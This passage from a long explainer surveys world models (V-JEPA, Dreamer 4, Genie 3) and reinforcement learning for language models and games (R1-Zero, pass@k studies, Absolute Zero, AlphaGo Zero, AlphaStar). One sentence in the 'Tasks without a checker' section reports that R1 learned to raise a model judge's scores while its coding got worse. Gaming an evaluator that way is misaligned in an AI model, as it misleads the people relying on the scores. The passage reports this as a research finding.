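Meta released V-JEPA, the first video version, in 2024. It hides large blocks of a video and predicts their embeddings from what remains visible. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) found it particularly good at tasks that require a detailed understanding of motion, where large networks trained on still images did worse.

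V-JEPA 2 followed in 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, without any text. Meta's researchers then froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor that takes actions into account, on less than 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public robot dataset. They gave it no rewards and no labels showing what the robot was doing or whether it succeeded.

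V-JEPA 2-AC controlled robot arms in tests at two labs that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained to imitate people, succeeded in 15% and 10%. V-JEPA 2-AC was less independent than this comparison suggests, because a person had to supply pictures of the intermediate stages of these tasks, such as the hand holding the cup. It also had trouble when the camera was moved to a different position.

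By LeCun's figures, a million hours of video is about 60 times what a four-year-old has seen, yet a four-year-old can put a box on a table without pictures of each stage. The explanation is not yet settled, but more visual data clearly isn't enough to close that gap.

A later version, V-JEPA 2.1, changed the training to capture more detail in each part of the picture, as *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) explains. Other researchers have reused the encoder. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) trained new predictors for it on 29,500 DROID episodes, then adapted them to a new robot arm with 200 recordings. These predictors also take written instructions.

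LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It has partnered with the healthcare company Nabla but has shown little in public so far. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported in September that AMI and its rivals would not discuss their products. Most of the evidence for JEPA still comes from Meta, universities and other start-ups. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the theory but found current models brittle. In November, NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) described a remedy that LeCun helped develop, a world model that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

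### Dreamer 4 and Genie 3

Google DeepMind has built world models that generate pictures. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, learned to play the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings, without practising in the real game. The recordings covered 2,541 hours of paid players' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. From these, one part of the system learned to predict how the game would respond to any action. A second part learned to imitate the players and then practised inside the predicted game, using reinforcement learning with rewards for reaching goals such as collecting wood.

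Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes a long chain of steps and more than 20,000 individual actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7% of games, the first success by a system that had learned only from recordings, and made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29%. Hafner and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3, one of Google's open vision-language models, to imitate the same players, and it did worse. Dreamer 4's world model was the better starting point even when they trained both only to imitate, so Dreamer 4's practice inside its world model doesn't explain the whole difference. For this game, training to predict video was better preparation for acting than Gemma's training on web data.

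The recorded actions were less important than the video. When the researchers gave the world model keystrokes for only 100 hours of the video, it still learned most of what the controls do. This matters because the internet has an enormous amount of video, but very little of it comes with a record of what people's hands were doing.

Genie 3, also from 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can walk around in, generating each frame as the user moves. It is more a possible training ground for other AI systems than an agent. Transformer notes that an agent can spend only a few minutes in one of its worlds and do little beyond walking and jumping. The company World Labs made a related criticism, that such models produce "what a viewer would see, not what is".

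Google has not published Genie 3's training data or said how the model processes text descriptions. The first Genie was trained on 30,000 hours of internet videos of platform games, and inferred the players' actions from the changes between frames. SIMA 2, one of the agents that DeepMind has placed in Genie 3's worlds, uses Gemini to understand and reason about instructions. A world model can therefore replace a language model for one task and still be used alongside one.

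### What each system takes from people

| System | Does it contain a language model? | Human-made data |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Yes | Web text and images, 130,000 robot demonstrations |
| π0 | Yes | Web text and images, over 10,000 hours of robot data |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Yes, from the Gemini family | Text, images and robot demonstrations |
| GPT-6.2 Astra driving a robot | Yes | Text and images, possibly robot data |
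| V-JEPA 2-AC | No | A million hours of internet video, under 62 hours of robot recordings |
| JEPA Dots | Only a small text encoder | Robot demonstrations, and the text that MiniLM learned from |
| Dreamer 4 | No | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| Genie 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but internet game videos for the first Genie |

V-JEPA 2-AC and Dreamer 4 show that a capable system doesn't have to contain a language model, but not that it can do without learning from people. *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), for example, lists the sources of the video that trained the first V-JEPA. They include HowTo100M, a collection of instructional videos, and Something-Something, for which people filmed themselves doing prescribed things with household objects. For both, people chose what to film, held the camera steady and kept the interesting part in view.

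World-model companies want much more of this material. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". First-person videos of ordinary tasks would be the most useful data, but they are much scarcer than text, so start-ups pay people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

These videos contain a lot of contingent information about the physical world, which machines could in principle collect without people. A thousand robots recording for 20 hours a day would produce a million hours of video in 50 days. The robots also wouldn't need demonstrations to learn what their own movements do. V-JEPA 2-AC learned only what followed from actions, not which actions were good. Aimless movement may work as well as skilled movement for learning this, as it did for the taxi networks. World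 models therefore seem to depend on human video for practical reasons, not because they strictly need it.

The robots' video would still be worse in some ways than the video people upload. A thousand robots in a few warehouses would keep recording the same shelves, while people upload videos from millions of different homes. And a robot trained only on video of its own movements would learn that a shirt can fold in countless ways, but not which of them its owner would recognise as folded.

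## Reinforcement learning that starts from a language model

A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it can't easily judge whether a robot has folded a shirt the way its owner likes. Where an automatic check exists, a language model can practise on problems without anyone showing it how to solve them. This kind of RL might let AI systems go beyond the human text they started from, or it might only bring out abilities they had already learned from that text.

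### Learning from checked answers

The model writes several answers to the same question, a checker scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores each answer relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards for all the answers to the same question. Suppose a model writes 16 answers and four of them are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens according to that answer's score.

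If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. For a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, this happens about 1% of the time. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts would produce a right answer in only one group out of 62,500. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, could start from random moves because every game has a winner, but random tokens practically never form a correct proof.

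### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this method to train R1-Zero. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They gave it questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers. Over 10,400 training steps, its success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

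Guo and colleagues deliberately gave R1-Zero no worked solutions during this training. They suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave out their checking and reflection when they write up a solution.

The base model, however, had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these contained a lot of reasoning, which let the model generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the pages also contained answers from OpenAI's models. To check that RL could work without such answers, they repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out shortly before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL, it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions, so human text was enough for RL to start from. People also supplied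 many of the questions for the RL stage, including exam problems, coding contests and bug reports from GitHub.

The choice of base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights brought no real improvement on the AIME, because their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was just as small but specialised in mathematics, did improve, so a model's training data probably matters as well as its size.

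### One attempt or many

The main evidence that RL only brings out existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has written n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate for that problem is:

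pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 0.5. A test's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model solves seven of them in 15% of its attempts and never solves the other three, so its pass@1 is 10.5%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it will almost certainly solve all seven, so its pass@256 is 70%. If RL raises the success rate on those seven problems to 40%, pass@1 rises to 28% but pass@256 stays at 70%, because the model has become much more reliable on problems it could already solve without learning to solve any new ones.

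Yue and colleagues found almost exactly this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 821 olympiad-level problems. PPO is an older RL method than GRPO.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After RL with PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| After 150 steps of RL with GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps of RL with GRPO | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Longer training made the model slightly better when it had one attempt at each problem and clearly worse when it had 256. On the 2024 AIME, a different RL-trained version of the same base model solved 19 problems when given many attempts, all of them among the 23 that the base model solved.

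A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess right, but luck can't explain the whole pattern. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and gets the right answer only because the errors cancel out. But when Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. The pattern was the same in coding, where a program has to pass a set of tests and guessing hardly ever works.

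A model distilled from R1 by training on its solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Learning from a stronger model can evidently add abilities that this amount of RL did not.

### Training for longer

NVIDIA's ProRL, also from 2025, tested whether RL would do more if it ran for much longer. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* credits ProRL with expanding the range of problems a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems, using a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model's single-attempt success rate rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the original model kept putting its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.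 The original model also wasn't a plain base model, because DeepSeek had already distilled R1 into it.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared ProRL's models with the original model question by question. Four of them had also worked on the NVIDIA report, so they had no obvious reason to judge its models harshly. They gave the models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original solved.

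Results varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, RL raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original model and the RL model both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, RL raised the success rate with one attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model reached 40% and the RL model only 30%. On three other puzzles, the RL model stayed ahead however many attempts the models had.

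Those three puzzles are evidence that RL can extend what a model solves. The mathematics tests were unlikely to show much expansion because the original model had already solved 91% of the questions at these budgets, leaving only 136 unsolved. Still, the losses are hard to dismiss, and NVIDIA reports that ProRL's improvement slowed and sometimes reversed after thousands of steps.

### Combining steps the model already knows

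Several 2026 papers shift the dispute from whole problems to the steps within them. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates new abilities by making a model more reliable at sub-tasks it can already do. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 90% per step, it will solve the problem 35% of the time. With 50 steps, the same improvement takes the model from practically never solving the problem, at about one in a quadrillion attempts, to solving it about once in 200.

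*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, trained models on the pairs, and then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after RL on single problems, and a model with 30 billion weights averaged 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. These averages over eight attempts don't show whether the original models would have caught up given thousands of attempts.

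Two experiments with artificial tasks seem to contradict each other. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), a model was first trained on examples that chained three functions. RL on more of these chains raised its accuracy on unseen chains of four from 4.8% to 42.6%, while the same amount of RL on single functions raised it to only 14.8%. But in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), a model that had seen only one-step examples learned almost nothing about two-step problems from RL. Across four versions of the training, it solved at most 1% of them in 64 attempts. Partial credit for correct pieces didn't help in two further runs.

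The results probably differ because the models started at different levels. The first model already solved 4.8% of the longer chains, so some groups of answers contained a right one. The second had produced no correct program in 512 attempts at each of 500 two-step problems, so RL had nothing to reward. A developer can sometimes get around this by starting with easier problems and working up, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model could do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a position between the two camps, attributing the gain on hard competition problems to a few decisions that the base model would not have made.

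RL seems to add new abilities when they consist of steps the model can already perform. Pretraining supplies those steps and usually enables the model's first, rare successes at combining them.

### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still needed questions written by people. Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in May 2025, has a language model write its own. Each task is to work out what a short Python program outputs, which input would produce a given output, or which program turns given inputs into their outputs. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

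The same model sets the tasks and solves them. It gets a reward of 1 for each correct solution. For setting a task, it gets 1 minus its average success rate on that task, so a task solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75. But a task that it always or never solves gives no reward. Zhao and colleagues began the process with a single program that returns its input.

This training raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on coding and mathematics tests by 10.2 points, to 50.4%, which was higher than the scores of similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Its score on the mathematics tests alone rose by 15.2 points, though it had practised only on code.

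"Zero data" means that this stage used no questions, answers or worked solutions from people. The model had already learned Python, English and a lot of mathematics in pretraining, from trillions of tokens of mostly human text. It couldn't have learned what a triangle or a probability is from predicting the output of short programs, so the mathematics gain must come largely from better use of what it learned in pretraining. Cowsik and colleagues started self-play from random weights, which contain no such knowledge.

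The results also depended on the starting model. The gains were 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, but only 3.2 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B began with lower mathematics scores than the general version and finished with slightly higher ones, perhaps because the self-play tasks were all in code. These differences between base models of similar size suggest that the human-made part of the system matters.

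### Tasks without a checker

Most work can't be checked by running a Python program. Guo and colleagues found that when another model judged the answers, R1 could learn to get higher scores from the judge while its coding got worse. They therefore used human-checked examples for tasks such as writing, and limited RL with model judges to a short period.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained agents to learn from their own actions without any reward. An agent learning to book flights might enter an invalid date, see the error message, and learn to predict that message. It can also compare its own choice with an expert's and explain why the expert's was better. Across eight environments, including websites and tool use, training this way beat imitation alone, and it could match imitation with half the expert data or less. It also gave later RL a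 better starting point. But the agents still began as pretrained language models, used expert demonstrations, and could learn from error messages only because they could read them.

### More compute, little new information

R1-Zero's RL took about 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek had spent about 2.66 million on pretraining the base model, so RL added roughly 4%.

A model trained with as much compute for RL as for pretraining would still get less than half of its knowledge from RL. R1-Zero generated 512 answers in each of its 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million in total. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, so all the verdicts together carried less than 700 kilobytes, about as much as the plain text of one long novel. Most of the compute went into generating the answers and adjusting the weights. The verdicts can still change a model's behaviour enormously by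 reinforcing the habits that work, but they can't add much knowledge of subjects like history or medicine.

R1-Zero's results on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, are consistent with this. Its score rose from 20.1% to 30.3%, although its RL training used reasoning problems. Most likely the base model already contained many of these facts and RL made it better at retrieving them. In the terms used for self-play pretraining, RL with checked answers supplies very little contingent information, however much compute it uses.

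### Does human data set a ceiling?

In October 2026, language models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was an unusually clear test of the argument, which people sometimes make, that a system that learns from human text can never know more than people do.

The hypothesis concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had reduced this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, which is still exponential. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that exponential growth is unavoidable because there is some fixed number δ above zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn)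 steps on the hardest cases.

OpenAI's AI proved this false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The exponent in the new algorithms' running time grows more slowly than n, so large enough problems take less than 2^(δn) time, however small the positive constant δ is.

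No book or website contained such an algorithm. Much research relied on the assumption that none existed, so a model that only repeated the balance of opinion in its training data would have described the hypothesis as probably true. Training on human data therefore need not limit a system to human knowledge, at least where a program can check the work.

This is compatible with most of what Yue and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in a sense every proof is already in the base model. Suppose a proof is 10,000 tokens long and the base model gives each token a probability of 0.99. The chance of writing the whole proof is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. If training raises the probability to 0.999 per token, the chance becomes about 1 in 22,000. Real problems have many valid proofs, and the refutations probably depended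 partly on pretraining, partly on RL and partly on a long search. But the example shows how making an existing solution more likely can amount to discovering it. Pass@256 can't detect the difference, because success within 256 attempts is very unlikely in both cases.

The refutations are much weaker evidence of independence from human data, because the models learned what 3-SAT is, and decades of techniques for attacking it, from what people had written. Mathematics is also a favourable case because logic alone determines the answer. Reasoning alone cannot show which of two untested drugs works better, so a person or robot has to test them.

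Human data could also restrict which solutions a system finds without capping its ability. Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps RL by making sensible answers common enough to earn rewards, but also limits it by keeping the model close to the kinds of answers in its training data. An approach unlike anything in human mathematics might be so improbable that the model never tries it, and its test scores would not reveal the omission.

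## Reinforcement learning that starts from nothing

A system that starts from random weights has no human habits to keep it away from unfamiliar solutions. But it must earn its first reward without the help of human knowledge, and it learns nothing from RL until it does. DeepMind used no human examples in Go but relied heavily on them in the video game StarCraft.

### What replaced human games in Go

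In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. No computer can check every possible game, so a program has to judge which moves are worth considering and who is winning. The first AlphaGo used two networks. One learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through RL, while the other learned to predict who would win. The program then searched several moves ahead, concentrating on the moves that the first network suggested. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

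In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero has a single network that starts from random weights and receives only the positions of the stones. It outputs a probability for each move and an estimate, v, of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one works its way down the tree of possible moves, always taking the move with the highest score:

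score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average estimate for the positions that the search has reached through move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N is the number of simulations so far from this position, n(a) is how many of them tried a, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. The search has tried move A 80 times, with an average estimate of 0.5 and a network probability of 0.6. It has tried move B 10 times, with an average estimate of 0.4 and a network probability of 0.3. A scores about 0.57 and B about 0.67, so the search tries B next. This lets it test moves to which the network gives too low a probability.

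After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · ln p(a)

Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the probability the search assigned to it. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) If the network gave a move 20% and the search gave it 70%, training pushes the network's probability towards 70%. The next search then starts with better suggestions and finds even better moves. The search replaces human experts as the source of better moves for the network to copy.

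After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0, using four of Google's AI chips against its opponent's 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, used the same network design and learning method but started from human games. It also kept some hand-designed inputs from the older programs, so the match doesn't show whether, or how much, the human games alone held it back.

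### Predicting people and beating them

Silver and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network purely to predict moves in games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. It also played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

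So a network that predicts experts more accurately than another can still be worse at the task itself. This comparison is a little unfair to human data, because the games on the server were between amateurs and the network trained to imitate them had no RL afterwards. It shows the limits of imitation alone, not of imitation followed by RL.

The self-taught program rediscovered a lot of what people know. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals memorise, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It did not understand ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn almost immediately, until much later in training. A system that learns from experience alone may therefore reach many of the same ideas as people, at least where the task rewards them, though in a different order.

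*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied the same approach to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91% of its shogi games against Elmo, a champion program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its evaluation of each position must have been far better. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that AlphaZero outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries of the Go board, one of the few pieces of human knowledge left in the earlier program.

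### What people still supplied

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero the exact rules of Go, so its search could work out the result of any move without playing it. They also gave it a clear way to determine the winner. Human scoring rules for Go are ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so the developers used a formal scoring system in training.

The third thing was speed. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. If an average game lasts 200 moves, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations, which would have taken about 50,000 years at one per second. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, learned to predict the results of its moves instead of looking them up in the rules during its search, but it still trained in a simulator that enforced the rules and determined the winner.

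Go is also unusual in how little of it has to be learned by observation. In the terms used for self-play pretraining, it contains almost no contingent information. The rules fit on a page, and everything about good play follows from them by computation. Human games could therefore only have saved AlphaGo Zero time, and Silver and colleagues estimate that learning without human data took just a few more hours.

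### Why AlphaStar started from people

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program, has roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, whereas a Go program has at most 362. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) describes how this makes better strategies hard to learn. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might be better, but using them takes thousands of correct steps, and an agent that builds a few and handles them badly will lose more often. RL then makes it less likely to build aircraft.

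AlphaStar began by imitating human StarCraft players. Its network learned from 971,000 recorded games between players in the top 22%, which put it above 84% of ranked players. It then played against other versions of itself for 44 days. Simple self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies without improving, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. To avoid this, Vinyals and colleagues kept a league of almost 900 past and present versions, some of which trained only to find the main agents' weaknesses. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

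It also used the human games during RL. The agents received a penalty for choosing differently from the network that imitated people, and sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had put up buildings. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions without some or all of these uses of human data to find out how much each one mattered. The ratings are on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0.

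| How the agent used human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no RL | 936 |
| As a starting point for RL | 1,020 |
| Also with a penalty for differing from the imitator | 1,400 |
| Also with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human data scored below the game's easiest built-in opponent, a program meant for beginners that scored 418. Reinforcement learning that started from human play scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Most of the remaining gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training, which is almost the reverse of what happened in Go.

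These experiments used one map, a simplified league and 10 billion steps of training, about a twentieth of what each agent got in the full run. An agent without human data got almost nowhere with that much practice, but more might have been enough, since StarCraft, like Go, runs on rules that a computer can simulate. Human games also showed how people tend to play, which can't be worked out from the rules alone and matters to a program that has to beat them.

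### The odds of a first success

Random exploration quickly becomes hopeless as the sequence of choices needed to earn a reward gets longer. Suppose an agent has ten choices at each step and earns a reward only for one particular sequence of fifty choices. Choosing at random, it succeeds on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A computer that had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang would have had about a 4 in 10²⁴ chance of succeeding. In StarCraft, two steps allow more combinations than these fifty, although many of those combinations have much the same effect.

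Real tasks usually have many solutions, but that may not help much. With 10³⁰ rewarded sequences instead of one, the agent would still need about 10²⁰ attempts. Extra help improves the odds much more. The table again assumes a single rewarded sequence, and an agent that reliably repeats whatever earned it a reward.

| Help that the agent gets | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁵⁰ |
| A reward after every ten correct steps | 50 billion |
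| A reward after every five correct steps | 1 million |
| A reward after every correct step | 500 |
| No extra rewards, but human training that makes each step 80% likely to be right | 70,000 |
| The same human training and a reward after every five correct steps | 30 |

A curriculum can be as effective as rewarding every step. If the agent begins one step from the goal, it needs about ten attempts to find the last step. It can then begin two steps away, then three, and learn all fifty steps in about 500 attempts.

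Help such as rewards for intermediate steps or starting positions near the goal contains information about the solution, which a person usually has to provide. A badly chosen reward can also teach an agent to collect points without ever finishing the task. Go is a rare case in which nobody has to provide this help, because self-play acts as a curriculum. A beginner who plays another beginner wins about half the time, and the opponent improves at the same rate.

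OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a complicated team video game, from rewards and self-play, without human replays. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it defeated a professional team and 99.4% of online players. But it still relied on a good deal of human knowledge about how to play, because its developers designed rewards for intermediate achievements and wrote fixed code for parts of the game. They also simplified some rules and limited the choice of characters.

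### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, think experience will soon matter far more than human data in AI generally. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that text can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet. They want data that improves as the agent does, which means data from its own interactions with the world.

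They expect agents that learn this way to have four features. The agents will have long streams of experience, so a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet for months and learn from the results, whereas a chatbot mostly handles short, separate conversations. They will act through many channels besides dialogue, such as running code, operating a telescope or controlling a laboratory's robot arm. Their rewards will come from the consequences of their actions, such as whether people who eat a cake report that it was good, rather than from an expert's guess after reading the recipe. And they will plan by predicting the effects of their actions, possibly reasoning in ways quite unlike human language.

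Silver and Sutton use history to argue for that last feature. An AI trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Better theories came from experiments. They write that without contact with the world, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

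This is a convincing case against imitation alone, but a weaker one against systems that start from human data, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 came from models that had learned from human text. Silver and Sutton could fairly say those results support their view, since the models also practised on problems with checkable answers. They give a similar example in DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error.

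AlphaProof also began with a pretrained language model. The essay describes today's technology as a sufficient foundation, if developers choose the right algorithms. It suggests that an agent could use an LLM's computations to choose actions or evaluate their consequences while it plans. People would still set the agent's goals, and their feedback would adjust how the agent combines signals such as heart rate and hours of sleep into a reward. Human data would remain part of what a system learns from, but Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of it will support a large amount of independent learning.

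### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and investors value it at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Four of its seven cofounders, including Silver, worked on AlphaStar, so they know from experience how hard it is to train a system without human examples. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM" and reports that it plans to build RL "superlearners". It will train them on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, a step that Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, describes as part of its pursuit of a self-learning AI.

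Sutton instead wants to build an AI that learns in real time. He left Keen, games programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to pursue this, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Nichols (2026) says in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that Oak Lab hopes its agent will one day run on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

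The lab's reasoning begins with the big world hypothesis, which Sutton and Javed explain in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to this hypothesis, the world is enormously more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep correcting as circumstances change. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. The hypothesis is also a good explanation of why Go was easy to learn from nothing. AlphaGo Zero's simulator could reproduce Go exactly because the game is fully defined by its rules.

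Sutton had set out a design for such an agent, called OaK, the year before. According to Amii's summary, *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every part of the system learns continually, and each weight has its own learned step size, which sets how much a new experience can change that weight. The agent also keeps creating its own abstractions. For example, a household robot might pick out a feature such as whether the fridge is open and set itself the task of opening it. It might then learn a skill for doing so, learn to predict the skill's results, and use those predictions to plan.

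These invented tasks could help with exploration, because they would act as intermediate rewards that nobody had to design. If they happened to divide the fifty-step problem into ten pieces, they would cut the number of attempts from 10⁵⁰ to about a million. But a kitchen contains thousands of features that a robot could learn to change, and most of them have nothing to do with making breakfast. The agent would need a way to tell which skills are worth having before it knows what they are for.

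Sutton also believes that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old, is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The research published on that algorithm in 2024 mainly addresses a related problem, which is that a network trained on one task after another gradually gets worse at learning new ones. Regularly resetting a few of the network's least useful units keeps it able to learn but doesn't guarantee that it keeps its old knowledge, so Sutton's claim about forgetting still needs evidence. For both companies, the best evidence so far is research that their founders published before starting them.

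In the same Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton estimated that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. This figure is a rough opinion, but it is surprisingly high for someone who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers RL to be "basic AI". It also leaves open whether the rest of intelligence can be built without LLMs.

### From board games to a bakery

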